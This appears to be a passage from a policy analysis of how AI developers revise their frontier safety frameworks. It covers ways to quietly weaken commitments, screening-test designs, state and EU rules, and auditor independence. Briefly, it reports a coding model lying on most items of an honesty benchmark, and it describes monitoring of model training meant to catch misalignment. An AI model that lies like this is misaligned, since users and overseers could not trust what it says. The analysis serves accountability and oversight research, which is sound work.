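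OpenAI promised to make its meaning explicit in a future version. On May 28 it published a separate document for legal requirements, and OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. On August 18 it still described changes to that framework as forthcoming. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among its practices for internal deployment. That narrows the gap in what the company does, but a description of current practice doesn't establish what the framework requires.

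The framework was even vaguer about the next level, Critical. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, but did not say what they would be. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached Critical in cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards. A reviewer could check that these went beyond the safeguards for High, but not whether they were weaker than OpenAI had promised, because the framework had not described them.

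### Google's "material increase" and xAI's 50% limit

Google has promised new evaluations when an update to a model brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". According to Gallagher, it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of Gemini 3, in February 2026. The new version scored 84.6% on a benchmark of visual puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson said the existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on the older model. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations. Outsiders can argue that a score 2.7 times as high is a material increase, but Google had not said how large an increase would count.

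xAI did give a number. Its first draft framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and the fuller version came out that August, six months after a deadline the company had set itself. This version contained the 50% limit on lying in the MASK benchmark, which anyone could compare with the 71.9% that the coding model Grok Code Fast 1 scored.

Gallagher rejects xAI's explanation that the limit didn't cover coding models, because the danger of losing control is arguably greater for models that act as agents. The explanation is also hard to accept because it came only after the fact, as did OpenAI's about its missing condition. Both companies disputed the scope of a commitment, but because xAI had set a numerical limit, readers could see exactly how far the model exceeded it.

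If xAI had promised "an acceptable level of honesty", critics could still have called the model dishonest but would have struggled to show that the company had broken its own policy. Anthropic's policy sets no maximum rate of lying, so no score on MASK could show that the company had broken such a limit.

A numerical limit can also change what a company builds. xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which scored 49%, just under the limit. The score doesn't show whether the company made the model more honest in general or adjusted it until it passed. The limit was lenient, since a model could lie almost half the time and still comply.

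### The objection that strict tests discourage promises

xAI's experience is a warning to other developers. If naming a limit leads to accusations of breaking it, a cautious lawyer will advise against naming one. Public lists of broken promises have the same effect. They can also mislead, because a company that makes ten real commitments and breaks two may well be safer than one that makes none.

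A public scorecard could correct for this by ranking a developer that has promised nothing on a topic below one that has promised something and not yet delivered. But most commitments are too vague and too different from each other for readers to compare. A screening test can address the problem more directly by penalizing vague wording, as in the last two rows of the earlier calculation. The available designs do this in different ways, and some also discourage precision.

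### Requiring a minimum before light screening

Light screening can be a privilege that a clause has to earn. A reviewer would let small revisions through quickly only if the existing clause was complete enough for a comparison to mean something. A complete clause might have these parts:

| Part | Too vague | Complete |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "Significant updates" | Any update that raises a score on a listed benchmark by a tenth |
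| Scope | Not stated | All models, including those for coding |
| Action | "Appropriate testing" | At least 600 hours of outside red-teaming |
| Deadline | "In a timely manner" | Before anyone outside the team uses the model |
| Evidence | Not stated | A published summary of the results |

A clause with a part missing would go to full review whenever the developer revised it. But a developer rarely needs to revise a vague clause, so the reviewers should also examine incomplete clauses once a year until the developer completes them.

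The list has to name topics as well as parts, or a developer could escape the test by leaving a topic out. It could start from the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, which asks developers to specify risk thresholds in advance, commit to particular safeguards at each one, and be prepared to pause if the safeguards are not in place. For security, the review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called on the company to state which attackers it planned to withstand and which it did not, as Anthropic's policy did. Greenblatt could object to Anthropic's change on insiders in May 2025 because the earlier text had stated which insiders it excluded.

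This design answers the objection fairly well, because a developer gains little by staying vague. But the developer might instead write precise, useless numbers, such as "at least one hour of red-teaming". Checking whether a clause has all its parts can't catch that, so the first complete version needs a full review of its strength. Reviewers could also publish each developer's numbers side by side.

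Someone also has to write the minimum-content rule. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board of experts sets the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. She also reports the policy analyst Dean Ball's view that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. The rule avoids part of that problem because it requires a number without fixing its value. If a developer honestly can't give a number, as with Anthropic's buffer, the rule could accept a method and a date for choosing one.

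### Comparing the text with practice

A reviewer can also compare a developer's plans with its past practice. Suppose the developer promises "an appropriate amount" of red-teaming in its framework, and its last three safety reports record 600, 450 and 500 hours. The reviewer takes the lowest figure, 450, as the baseline. If the next model gets 400 hours, the cut goes to full review, even though the framework hasn't changed.

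Anthropic's promise to keep to the safeguards in its Risk Reports, or report noteworthy departures, is a mild form of this. The company also says it should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that lasting changes don't significantly increase the risk. Outsiders can therefore see the baseline, but Anthropic can move away from it without a review.

A developer's actual practice is a particularly useful baseline when it is stricter than the written policy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system that the company requires for all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that use tools, once a model is at least as capable as its Sol model. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the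 work it covers, so there will be pressure to trim it.

OpenAI says it will bring these safeguards together in a future version of its framework. If the new text promised only "monitoring where appropriate", a comparison with the 2025 framework might show an improvement, even though the new text would leave OpenAI free to do much less than it was doing in August 2026.

The objection applies more strongly to this design. A developer that does more than it promised raises its own baseline, so it may decide to do only the minimum or to publish less about what it does. Using the lowest of several recent figures as the baseline would allow some extra effort without raising it. Reviewers could also let a developer label a new measure a six-month trial and drop it without review. They would have to compare similar models, because a small model may need less testing than a large one. None of this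 works if the developer keeps its practice secret, so an auditor would need access to the records.

### Strict readings and worked examples

The strict reading, which stops developers from passing off changes as clarifications, also works on a policy that nobody has revised. Courts similarly interpret an ambiguous insurance contract against the insurer that drafted it. Under the strict reading, OpenAI would have had to either put the misalignment safeguards in place for GPT-5.3-Codex or submit its narrower reading for review before relying on it.

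This design is the least open to the objection, because a developer can avoid the penalty for unclear wording by writing clearly in advance. Clear wording also helps the developer's own staff. Karnofsky says people at Anthropic disagreed about whether the ASL-3 security standard was meant to stop technically skilled employees who had authorised access to model weights.

But the strict reading works better for ambiguous text than for vague text. An ambiguous sentence has a few distinct meanings, and a reviewer can pick the most demanding. A vague word like "appropriate" doesn't have a set of distinct meanings to pick from. One reasonable reader may expect 600 hours of testing and another 2,000, and a reviewer who always chose the higher figure would in effect be writing the policy. Vague clauses need the minimum-content rule instead.

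A developer can remove much of the ambiguity by publishing worked examples with each commitment. Reviewers' scenarios test a revision after someone has drafted it, whereas these examples would bind the developer from the beginning. In each of the three disputes, one example could have settled the main question before the release:

| Commitment | Question for a worked example | The company's answer when the case arose |
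|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's misalignment safeguards | Do they apply if nobody can measure the model's autonomy reliably? | No |
| xAI's limit on lying | Does it apply to a model designed for coding? | No |
| Google's promise of new evaluations | Does a reasoning mode count if it more than doubles a benchmark score? | Existing evaluations apply, though it had done more |

Each example is another precise promise, so a developer that fears being caught breaking one will choose easy examples. To counter this, outsiders could pick at least one example for every commitment. The developer could answer "undecided" if it agreed to send the case to full review should it ever arise. That would let the developer admit it doesn't know the answer yet, without letting it decide alone on the day of a release.

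### Making precise promises cheaper to correct

All these designs discourage vagueness, but a test can also reduce the penalty for making a precise commitment that proves wrong. If a developer reports early, with evidence, that a number isn't working, the reviewers could look only at that clause and answer within two weeks. Anthropic could have used this process for its sixfold buffer by showing that nobody could measure the margin and proposing a substitute.

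A quick route for correcting mistaken commitments is open to abuse, because a developer could call any inconvenient commitment a mistake. Reviewers could limit the route to problems the developer reported before the commitment applied to a model it was about to release. They could also require the substitute to serve the same purpose. For example, a developer that could not measure a buffer would have to offer some other protection against crossing a threshold unnoticed.

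A developer that expects to learn more can also put a review date in the promise. It might commit to "at least 600 hours for every model, to be reviewed in July 2027", with the 600 hours staying in force until full reviewers approve a different figure. The developer could then argue for 400 hours at the scheduled review without announcing a retreat. Outsiders would have a number to check in the meantime, and the developer would gain nothing by missing the review, since the 600 hours would still apply.

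## Which of these tactics would current laws and company rules catch?

California's frontier AI law has the closest thing to a screening question now in force. A developer that changes its framework must decide whether the change is a "material modification" and, if so, publish and justify it. The European Union's code of practice and Anthropic's own rules apply the same procedure to every change. None of the three requires independent review before a change that weakens the framework takes effect, so at most they ensure that someone besides the drafters hears about it.

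### California's 30-day rule

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) places its main duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must publish a framework covering ten topics, including capability thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights. They must also comply with the framework and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

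The law doesn't define "material", so the developer first decides whether a change is material, and only the state's Attorney General can contest that decision in court. The law also doesn't specify which earlier version to compare a change with, or whether to count several changes together. The legislature told courts to interpret the law liberally to serve its purposes, and the Attorney General could use that instruction to argue that thirteen one-week delays were one material modification. The developer would reply that each delay was a separate modification and that none was material.

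The 30 days start when the developer makes the change. In the earlier example of an April release, the developer cut its red-teaming requirement on April 1 and released the model on April 2. California would let it wait until May 1 to publish the new text. But its safety report, published on May 2, would be a month late, because a developer must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Deploying includes giving the model to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model, so giving it to ordinary trial customers counts.

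That example also shows a gap in the drafting. On April 2, the only published framework still required 600 hours of red-teaming. The Attorney General could argue that the release was a violation because the developer had to comply with the published text until it replaced it. The developer could respond that the 30 days exist to let it act first and publish afterwards.

The penalty is up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. A developer at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day. The law doesn't specify whether each day or each model counts as a separate violation, which could affect the total penalty more than the $1 million maximum does.

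Two other provisions may do more against quiet weakenings than the 30-day rule. One bans materially false or misleading statements, in any document, about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A developer that described a serious weakening as a minor edit could be liable even if the weakened policy was voluntary. But the ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, and a developer with a plausible reading of its old text will usually claim that exemption.

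The other provision protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a suspected violation to the Attorney General, and a large developer must also give them an anonymous way to report internally, with monthly updates on its response. If staff are following an unpublished interpretation of the framework, these employees may be the only people able to notice. Employees in other jobs must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

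### New York's version

The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the final text of the state's RAISE Act, repeats California's 30-day rule almost word for word. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed it on March 27, 2026, but it does not apply until January 1, 2027.

New York's law requires a little more detail than California's. A Californian framework must describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while a New York one must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" it. A promise of "appropriate testing at suitable intervals" would be harder to defend in New York. The state is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services that can make regulations and could conceivably define "material", which California left to the courts.

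New York's RAISE Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer that failed to publish three material revisions would risk $7 million in New York and $3 million in California. The original act set maximums of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Members of the public cannot sue under the act.

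### The European code

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI models. Developers can sign the code to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, or show it another way, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could start enforcing the Act's duties for these developers on August 2, 2026, for instance by requesting information or recalling a model. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

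Under the code, the developer must write a changelog for every update, material or not, explaining how and why the framework changed, with a version number and a date. It must also give the EU's AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of confirming the update, so the regulator sees even the parts that the public may never see.

The code requires the developer to reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework has become inadequate or that it isn't following the framework. Because the assessment covers the whole framework, it should reveal a testing interval that has gradually grown from three months to eight. But the developer carries out the assessment itself, and the code doesn't require it to compare the framework with any earlier version.

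The framework must also stay "at least state-of-the-art". If other leading developers test every three months, an eight-month interval might fail that standard even if the developer had announced each step. Neither state has a comparable minimum standard. How well this standard works depends on who decides what counts as state of the art, and for now developers supply most of the evidence.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | EU code | Anthropic's policy |
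|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides if a change is material | The developer, then a court | The developer, then a court | Nobody, as every update counts | Nobody, as every change counts |
| Baseline | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The prior draft |
| Do changes add up? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated, but the whole text gets a yearly assessment | Not stated |
| When notice is due | Within 30 days after the change | Within 30 days after the change | To the AI Office, within five business days of confirmation | By the day the change takes effect |
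| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | AI Act fines | None |

### What the developers promise

Anthropic's rule on notice is stricter than either state's, since the company publishes every change by the day it takes effect. Its policy is weaker on changes in interpretation. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who proposes policy changes together with the chief executive, is also responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". If the officer decides that an existing sentence is more lenient than readers thought, the amendment clause doesn't apply, and the decision needs no board vote or changelog entry.

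About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The review excludes "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could report that the company had skipped the board vote on a revision, but not that the board had approved a bad one. Staff can report suspected violations anonymously, and since February 2026 they can also ask about them informally. If Anthropic confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board but doesn't have to tell the public.

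Anthropic sometimes does more than its amendment clause requires. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section of about three pages on everything that changed in the policy since the previous report, including both revised capability thresholds, the new coverage dates, redactions and governance. Anthropic had spread these changes over several versions, so the section gives a longer comparison than any single changelog entry.

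Other developers have promised less about how they revise their frameworks. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind promised an update at least once a year, or sooner if it had reason to think the framework was materially less adequate. That promise closely follows the European code. Neither procedure gives outsiders a say before a weaker version takes effect.

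State law won't necessarily improve these procedures at Meta, xAI or any other developer. California requires a large developer to describe how it updates its framework, including "any criteria that trigger updates". A developer with no such criteria could arguably comply by saying that its management revises the framework when it sees fit.

### The tactics against the rules

In the table, "open" means only enforcement could settle the question, and "no rule" means the text has no provision on the point. California and New York share a column because they have the same revision rule.

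| Tactic | California and New York | EU code | Anthropic's version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting a change | Open: each piece may be immaterial, and a court would have to decide whether to add them up | Partly caught: the AI Office gets every piece, but nobody has to combine them | Partly caught: the board approves every piece, but the changelog compares it only with the prior draft |
| Calling it a clarification | Open: the developer judges materiality first, and has a good-faith defence for a misleading label | Caught if the text changes, because the label makes no difference to the duty to notify | Caught if the text changes; no rule for a new reading of old text |
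| Moving a commitment | Open: the move may be material, and later edits count only if the new document is part of the framework | Mostly missed: the framework needs only a high-level description, so details can change elsewhere | Partly caught: the board approves the move, but later edits follow the other document's rules |
| Revising just before a release | Missed: notice can come 30 days after the change | Open: a two-week rule may or may not cover updates | Missed: same-day notice is enough |
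| Starting with vague text | Missed in California; open in New York, which requires detail | Partly caught: risk levels must be measurable, but safeguards can stay general | No rule |

Whether California's law would catch a moved commitment depends on its definition of a framework, which is "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". In the earlier example, a developer moved its rule on copying model weights into a Security Standard and then cut the number of approvers from two to one. The Security Standard looks like part of the framework under that definition, whatever its title, so the cut would need a published justification. The developer would argue that its framework is only the document it published under that name.

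If the Attorney General won that argument, it could also apply to documents other than annexes, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which documents protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic calls the policy voluntary and keeps a separate compliance framework for the law, but a court that judged documents by their content might treat both as binding. Anthropic would then face fines for breaking promises it had understood to be voluntary, and other developers would probably respond by promising less.

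California law makes it harder for a developer to redact a safety commitment than to move it to a private manual. To redact a sentence in its published framework, the developer needs one of the reasons listed in the law, such as protecting trade secrets or cybersecurity. It must also describe the redaction and keep the original for five years. If it moves the sentence to a private manual instead, its only duty is to justify the move, and that duty applies only if the move is material.

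In Europe, a signatory must have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before placing the model on the market. This deadline appears in the measure on creating a framework but not in the measure on updating one, so it is unclear whether the deadline applies only once or whether every new model needs a framework that has been settled for two weeks.

Anthropic's 2025 change on insiders took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4. The change predates the code, but the broad reading would have forbidden that schedule and the narrow reading would have allowed it. The code also requires developers to say which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders. Anthropic's new footnote still covered a few insiders, those who had no access to the weights and couldn't request it. The AI Office would have had to decide whether that was enough.

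The code is best at catching vague starting texts. For the main risks it names, a developer must define levels in terms of what a model can do. The levels must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The developer must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests, though the margin need only be "appropriate". A policy that promised only "appropriate testing at suitable intervals" would not meet these requirements. The code is much less specific about what the safeguards are than about when they are due, since it requires only a "high-level description" of the safeguards at each level.

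### No public test yet

By early December 2026, no regulator was publicly known to have challenged a revision. That is little evidence of how well the rules work, because New York's act hasn't taken effect, the Commission has had its enforcement powers for four months, and California's law has been in force for less than a year. The most prominent accusation under the California law, over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex, concerned a new interpretation of an unchanged text.

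The AI Office may have privately asked developers about their revisions. California's Office of Emergency Services has less information. It receives confidential summaries of the risks from developers' internal use of their models, but no notice of framework changes. Developers send these summaries every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that they set themselves. In New York, the new office has to agree to the schedule.

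Some evidence should appear from January 2027, when California's Attorney General must start publishing yearly information on whistleblower reports. The information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers may learn that employees complained but not about which company.

### What outside trackers can see

Regulators have taken little public action, so outsiders do most of the checking. The Midas Project's Watchtower tracks changes to AI companies' published policies, and automated services track changes to many kinds of corporate documents.

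One such service, ConductAtlas (2026), recorded a change to the web page for OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework on July 12. OpenAI had removed the title from the opening line, and a loading indicator had appeared in the text. In September ConductAtlas recorded another change when the loading indicator disappeared. It correctly described both changes as formatting, but still calculated a new hash each time.

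In those entries, ConductAtlas counted eight sentences on the page before and after each change. A framework that covers ten topics can hardly fit into eight sentences, so the tracker was probably watching an introductory page. If so, OpenAI could rewrite a linked document without setting it off. The tracker also rates the severity of each change against the version just before it, so a developer could split a large weakening into smaller changes that each rated "low". A person could still use the archive to compare the first version with the last.

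Trackers can also lose a document when its name changes. Meta's 2025 policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. The second version, renamed the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, adds loss of control. In this case the new scope is broader, but software watching the old web address might have reported only that the page was gone.

METR's comparison records which elements each framework contains, so it would miss a developer stretching its testing interval from three months to eight. The framework would still contain a commitment about when to test. If the developer deleted that commitment altogether, the comparison would show the change once METR published a new edition.

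No tracker can see a private annex, an internal interpretation or a change in practice. For those, outsiders depend on auditors and employees.

### Proposals that would add a reviewer

Under the July 2026 text of the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act*, a bill in Congress, licensed outside organisations would assess whether a developer's framework is adequate. Representative Lori Trahan has since revised that text. The assessment would apply to "very large" developers, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) defines as those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of spending on AI over three years.

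A test of adequacy would help against vague starting texts, because the assessor could object to a weak framework even if it had never been revised. It would help less against well-timed revisions. A developer that weakened its framework the day after an assessment could release models under the new text until the next assessment, unless the revision itself triggered a review.

Two bills in New York would fill gaps in the RAISE Act. One would require large developers to hire an outside verifier every year to check whether they had followed their frameworks and whether their redactions were lawful. The verifier would also identify where vague wording or missing detail prevents anyone from assessing compliance. The other bill, from Senator Andrew Gounardes, would require the new state office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028. These duties would not require the verifier or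 the office to compare a framework with its earlier versions.

### The argument over light rules

California's legislators deliberately chose a light law. A legislative analysis of the bill said that it "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft called the approach "light-touch".

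Dean Ball argues that AI changes too fast for fixed standards, which favours this kind of law, and Anthropic's experience supports his argument. If California had written the first version of the company's policy into law in 2023, every developer would have been required to maintain a sixfold safety buffer, which nobody knew how to measure, until the legislature changed the law. Developers' experiments have also been useful to lawmakers. GovAI points out that company frameworks served as a foundation for the California, New York and European rules.

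Even a light law can impose penalties. When an xAI model exceeded the company's own limit on lying in 2025, xAI broke only a voluntary commitment. Today, a large developer could be fined for exceeding such a limit if it were part of the developer's legally required framework.

A developer can be fined for breaking promises it writes itself, so vague wording also lowers its legal risk. Larger fines strengthen the incentive to be vague unless the law also requires precision. Gallagher complains that companies write thin compliance documents alongside ambitious voluntary ones, which is what one would expect under such a law.

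Ball's argument is much stronger against rules about a framework's content (which tests to run and which safeguards to use) than against rules about revising it. Legislators don't need to predict the next model to decide whether a developer should give notice before or after it weakens a commitment, or which earlier version it should compare the new text with. California could have defined "material" and still left every safety standard to the developers.

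Even procedural rules have drawbacks, as the FDA found when manufacturers fought its 2011 guidance on modified devices. AI developers could respond to a strict definition of "material" by putting less in their legal frameworks from the start. A law that tightened the revision rule without requiring any minimum content would give them another reason to do so.

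## Which combination of test designs resists all five tactics, and at what cost?

The strengthened test below combines five of the earlier defences so that one can catch a weakening that another misses. The five are the anchor version, questions about effect, the commitment register, the version lock and minimum content.

### The strengthened test

The reviewer runs the test whenever a developer changes a document in its commitment register or starts relying on a new interpretation of an old sentence.

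1. Get the new text, the anchor version, and dated copies of every document in the register, including private ones.
2. Before reading the developer's explanation, list every difference in a commitment's wording, location and force, and in who may change it.
3. Check that each changed commitment has a trigger, a scope, an action, a deadline and a form of evidence. Send it to full review if any is missing. Once a year, do the same for unchanged commitments, using the developer's recent practice as the baseline.
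4. For each change, ask whether the new text permits anything that the anchor version ruled out on a strict reading. A number may move by up to a tenth of the anchor's figure. Treat doubt as a yes.
5. Ask the same question about all changes since the anchor version together, one topic at a time, without letting a gain offset a loss.
6. Let harmless changes take effect at once. For the rest, keep the old text in force until the full reviewers decide.
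7. Record which version each model in training must meet. If the framework changes later, the model must meet whichever text is stricter on each point.

The simple test covered thresholds, safeguards, testing and what outsiders can see. Step 5 now covers those topics, and step 4 is a single question about effect. The allowance of a tenth keeps trivial changes out of full review.

Step 2 is the most laborious, but some evidence suggests that reviewers need it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced individual commitments through twelve revisions of seven developers' frameworks. Eight of the revisions came with a published explanation, but the explanations left out 30% of the material changes and mentioned only the general area of another 34%. Readers couldn't identify 70% of the weakenings from the explanation, compared with 52% of the strengthenings. The gap almost disappears if a mention of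 the general area counts as disclosure. AI models did much of the coding and Zhu settled the disputed cases, so no second person has independently checked the results.

Zhu counts a change as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its trigger, who must act, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses, or what follows from a result. A reviewer could check for these changes in step 4.

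### A year-long attack

Suppose a developer's first published framework, which serves as the anchor version, makes three promises in January. The developer will test every model every 12 weeks, have outsiders do 400 hours of red-teaming before release, and carry out "appropriate monitoring" of staff who use unreleased models. At first it reviews every staff session with those models. In February it starts reviewing one in ten, which the vague wording allows. It then makes four revisions:

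| Date | Revision | Simple test | Strengthened test |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Tests every 13 weeks | Passes, since reviewers allow a week's slack | Passes, since 13 weeks is within a tenth of 12 |
| June 1 | Tests every 14 weeks, and "clarifies" that "release" means release to the general public | Passes | Both changes go to full review |
| September 1 | Tests every 15 weeks, and moves the 400 hours, word for word, to a public Testing Manual that the head of testing may edit | Passes | The move goes to full review |
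| November 30 | Cuts the manual's 400 hours to 250, a day before releasing a new model | Doesn't run, since the framework hasn't changed | The cut goes to full review |

The simple test flags none of the four revisions. Even if it had covered the manual, full review of the last revision would have begun only a day before the release.

The strengthened test's effect depends partly on the full reviewers. Suppose that in June they accept 14 weeks because the developer shows that its testers need the time. They reject the new definition of "release" because it would let trial customers use a model before the red-teaming. In September they allow the move once the developer makes the manual binding, gives it a changelog and requires board approval for changes. The November cut can't take effect until they have examined it. The new model began training in July, so the version lock requires 400 hours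 whatever they decide.

| | January | December, simple test | December, strengthened test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing interval | 12 weeks | 15 weeks | 15 weeks |
| Outside red-teaming | 400 hours | 250 hours | 400 hours |
| Red-teaming must come before | Any use outside the team | Release to the general public | Any use outside the team |
| Staff sessions reviewed | All | One in ten | One in ten |

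Two of the weakenings still get through. The first is the change from 14 weeks to 15, which passes because the reviewers approved 14 as the new anchor figure and 15 is within a tenth of it. The developer can gain at most another tenth this way after each full review, and a designer could prevent that by allowing no slack on a figure the reviewers have already relaxed once. The second is the cut in monitoring, which lasts eleven months, until the yearly check of unchanged commitments in January. It would be checked earlier only if someone inside the company reported it.

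The developer could also release the model on December 1 with only 250 hours of red-teaming. No screening test can prevent that, but the developer would be openly breaking its original promise instead of quietly relying on a new one.

### How the defences depend on each other

In the example, the anchor version did not protect the vague promise about monitoring staff. The reviewer therefore checks for minimum content before comparing texts, because a vague clause would pass as unchanged if the comparison came first.

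A version lock needs a reliable record of what each version contained. If the 400 hours had been in an unlogged internal document, the lock would hold the new model to the July 1 text, but by December nobody outside the company could establish what that text was. Public documents can have the same problem. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer changed the text of a framework file but kept the same web address or version label, and two of the changes were material. A lock should therefore identify a text by its hash rather than its web address or version label.

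The register also supports the anchor version, because a reviewer who compares only successive versions of a framework can't tell whether a missing commitment has moved to another document or been dropped. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said that the company would develop plans for security audits, which it expected to include independent checks of its threat modelling and tests by renowned experts. Version 3.0 left this out. Zhu traced it to the separate compliance framework, which says more briefly that Anthropic regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic didn't connect the two in its explanation of version 3.0. A register would have listed both wordings under one number, so a reviewer could have asked what the shorter one permits.

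A reviewer could save time by first approving edits that fit a fixed list of harmless types, but developers would then write their edits to fit the list. Suppose the list includes deleting duplicate text. In March a developer copies its red-teaming promise into a manual, which seems to strengthen the commitment. In June it deletes the original as a duplicate, and in September it edits the copy. The first two edits pass, and the third goes unnoticed if the register doesn't cover the manual. To prevent this, the list could allow the deletion only if the remaining copy is in the register, binds the developer as firmly as the original did, and is as hard to change.

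Defences can also interfere with each other. If the version lock holds a model already in training to a text that contains a mistake, the quick route for correcting mistakes does little for that model unless the full reviewers also exempt it from the lock.

### Who should run the test

The drafters could run the test fastest, since they know the text and can see every private document. But they know what they meant, which makes it hard for them to notice what else the words permit. The San Onofre case showed how much an operator can leave out when it screens its own change.

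A separate internal team would read with fresher eyes, but it works for the same managers who want the model released. Developers have promised little independent review. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Microsoft mentioned independent internal audit without making clear whether it covers AI risks or only procedure, and xAI promised to review its own compliance but not to have it independently audited. G42, an AI company based in Abu Dhabi, went furthest by committing to yearly external audits of whether it follows its framework.

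Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to form internal teams to monitor model safety by the same date. The pledges are voluntary, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and none of the dated commitments concerns revisions to safety frameworks. But the auditors and internal teams could also screen those revisions.

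The companies would also have to decide what kind of auditor to hire. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) compares six kinds of firm that could check whether a developer follows its framework. Large accounting firms know how to run such reviews but know little about frontier AI, while specialist evaluators such as METR have the opposite strengths. The paper therefore suggests combining them. For screening revisions, a law firm might be a better partner for the evaluators than an accounting firm, because most of the work is reading documents closely.

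Giving outsiders access also creates security risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A screening auditor needs access to policies and annexes but not to model weights, so a leak would probably do less damage.

The more serious problem is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. For half of 473 plants, the researchers and the state regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had a technical agency repeat a random 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, they also tied the auditors'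 pay to their accuracy.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new arrangement made such false reports 80% less likely, and the plants then reduced their pollution. Some firms audited plants in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new arrangement, so better auditors can't explain the whole result. The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

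AI developers could copy most of this by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. Checking the auditors' accuracy would be harder than it is for pollution readings, because an ambiguous sentence has no true value to check against. A second reader could repeat a sample of screenings, but two careful readers might still disagree.

A regulator could also do the screening itself. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Khan (2026) analysed an OpenAI proposal for a federal law that would rely on private auditors. She points out that there are hardly any qualified auditors today. She argues that because there are only about five frontier developers, government assessors might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent. But they would need expertise that mostly exists inside the companies, and the government would struggle to match the companies' pay.

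Khan also objects to OpenAI's proposal to let developers release a model when the government's evaluation is late. That would make the check weakest when evaluators are busiest. She suggests a limited extension instead. For policy revisions, the old text could stay in force for, say, two more weeks while the reviewers finish.

Anthropic has argued that broader outside review isn't yet feasible because no established organisations do it. GovAI replied that the company could help create such organisations by committing to work with them. The auditors hired this December will be a start. For now, it would be reasonable for the drafters to list the changes, an auditor they did not choose to run the test, and a public body to recheck some of the auditor's decisions.

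### What random audits can catch

Suppose a developer's drafters screen their own revisions, and an outside auditor checks a random 30% of those they clear. If the developer disguises four revisions that weaken the policy, each has a 70% chance of getting past the auditor. The chance that all four do is 0.7^4, or 24%, so the auditor has a 76% chance of catching at least one.

This assumes the auditor recognises every weakening it looks at. If it recognises only half, its chance of catching each one falls from 30% to 15%.

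| Share of cleared revisions checked | Auditor recognises every weakening | Auditor recognises half |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 19% |
| 30% | 76% | 48% |
| 50% | 94% | 68% |
| 100% | 100% | 94% |

The table gives the chance of catching at least one of the four weakenings, assuming that the auditor's mistakes are independent, which is optimistic. If all four depend on an edit to a manual that the auditor has no access to, it will miss all of them however many revisions it checks. It will do almost as badly with a change split across several revisions if it compares each revision only with the previous version.

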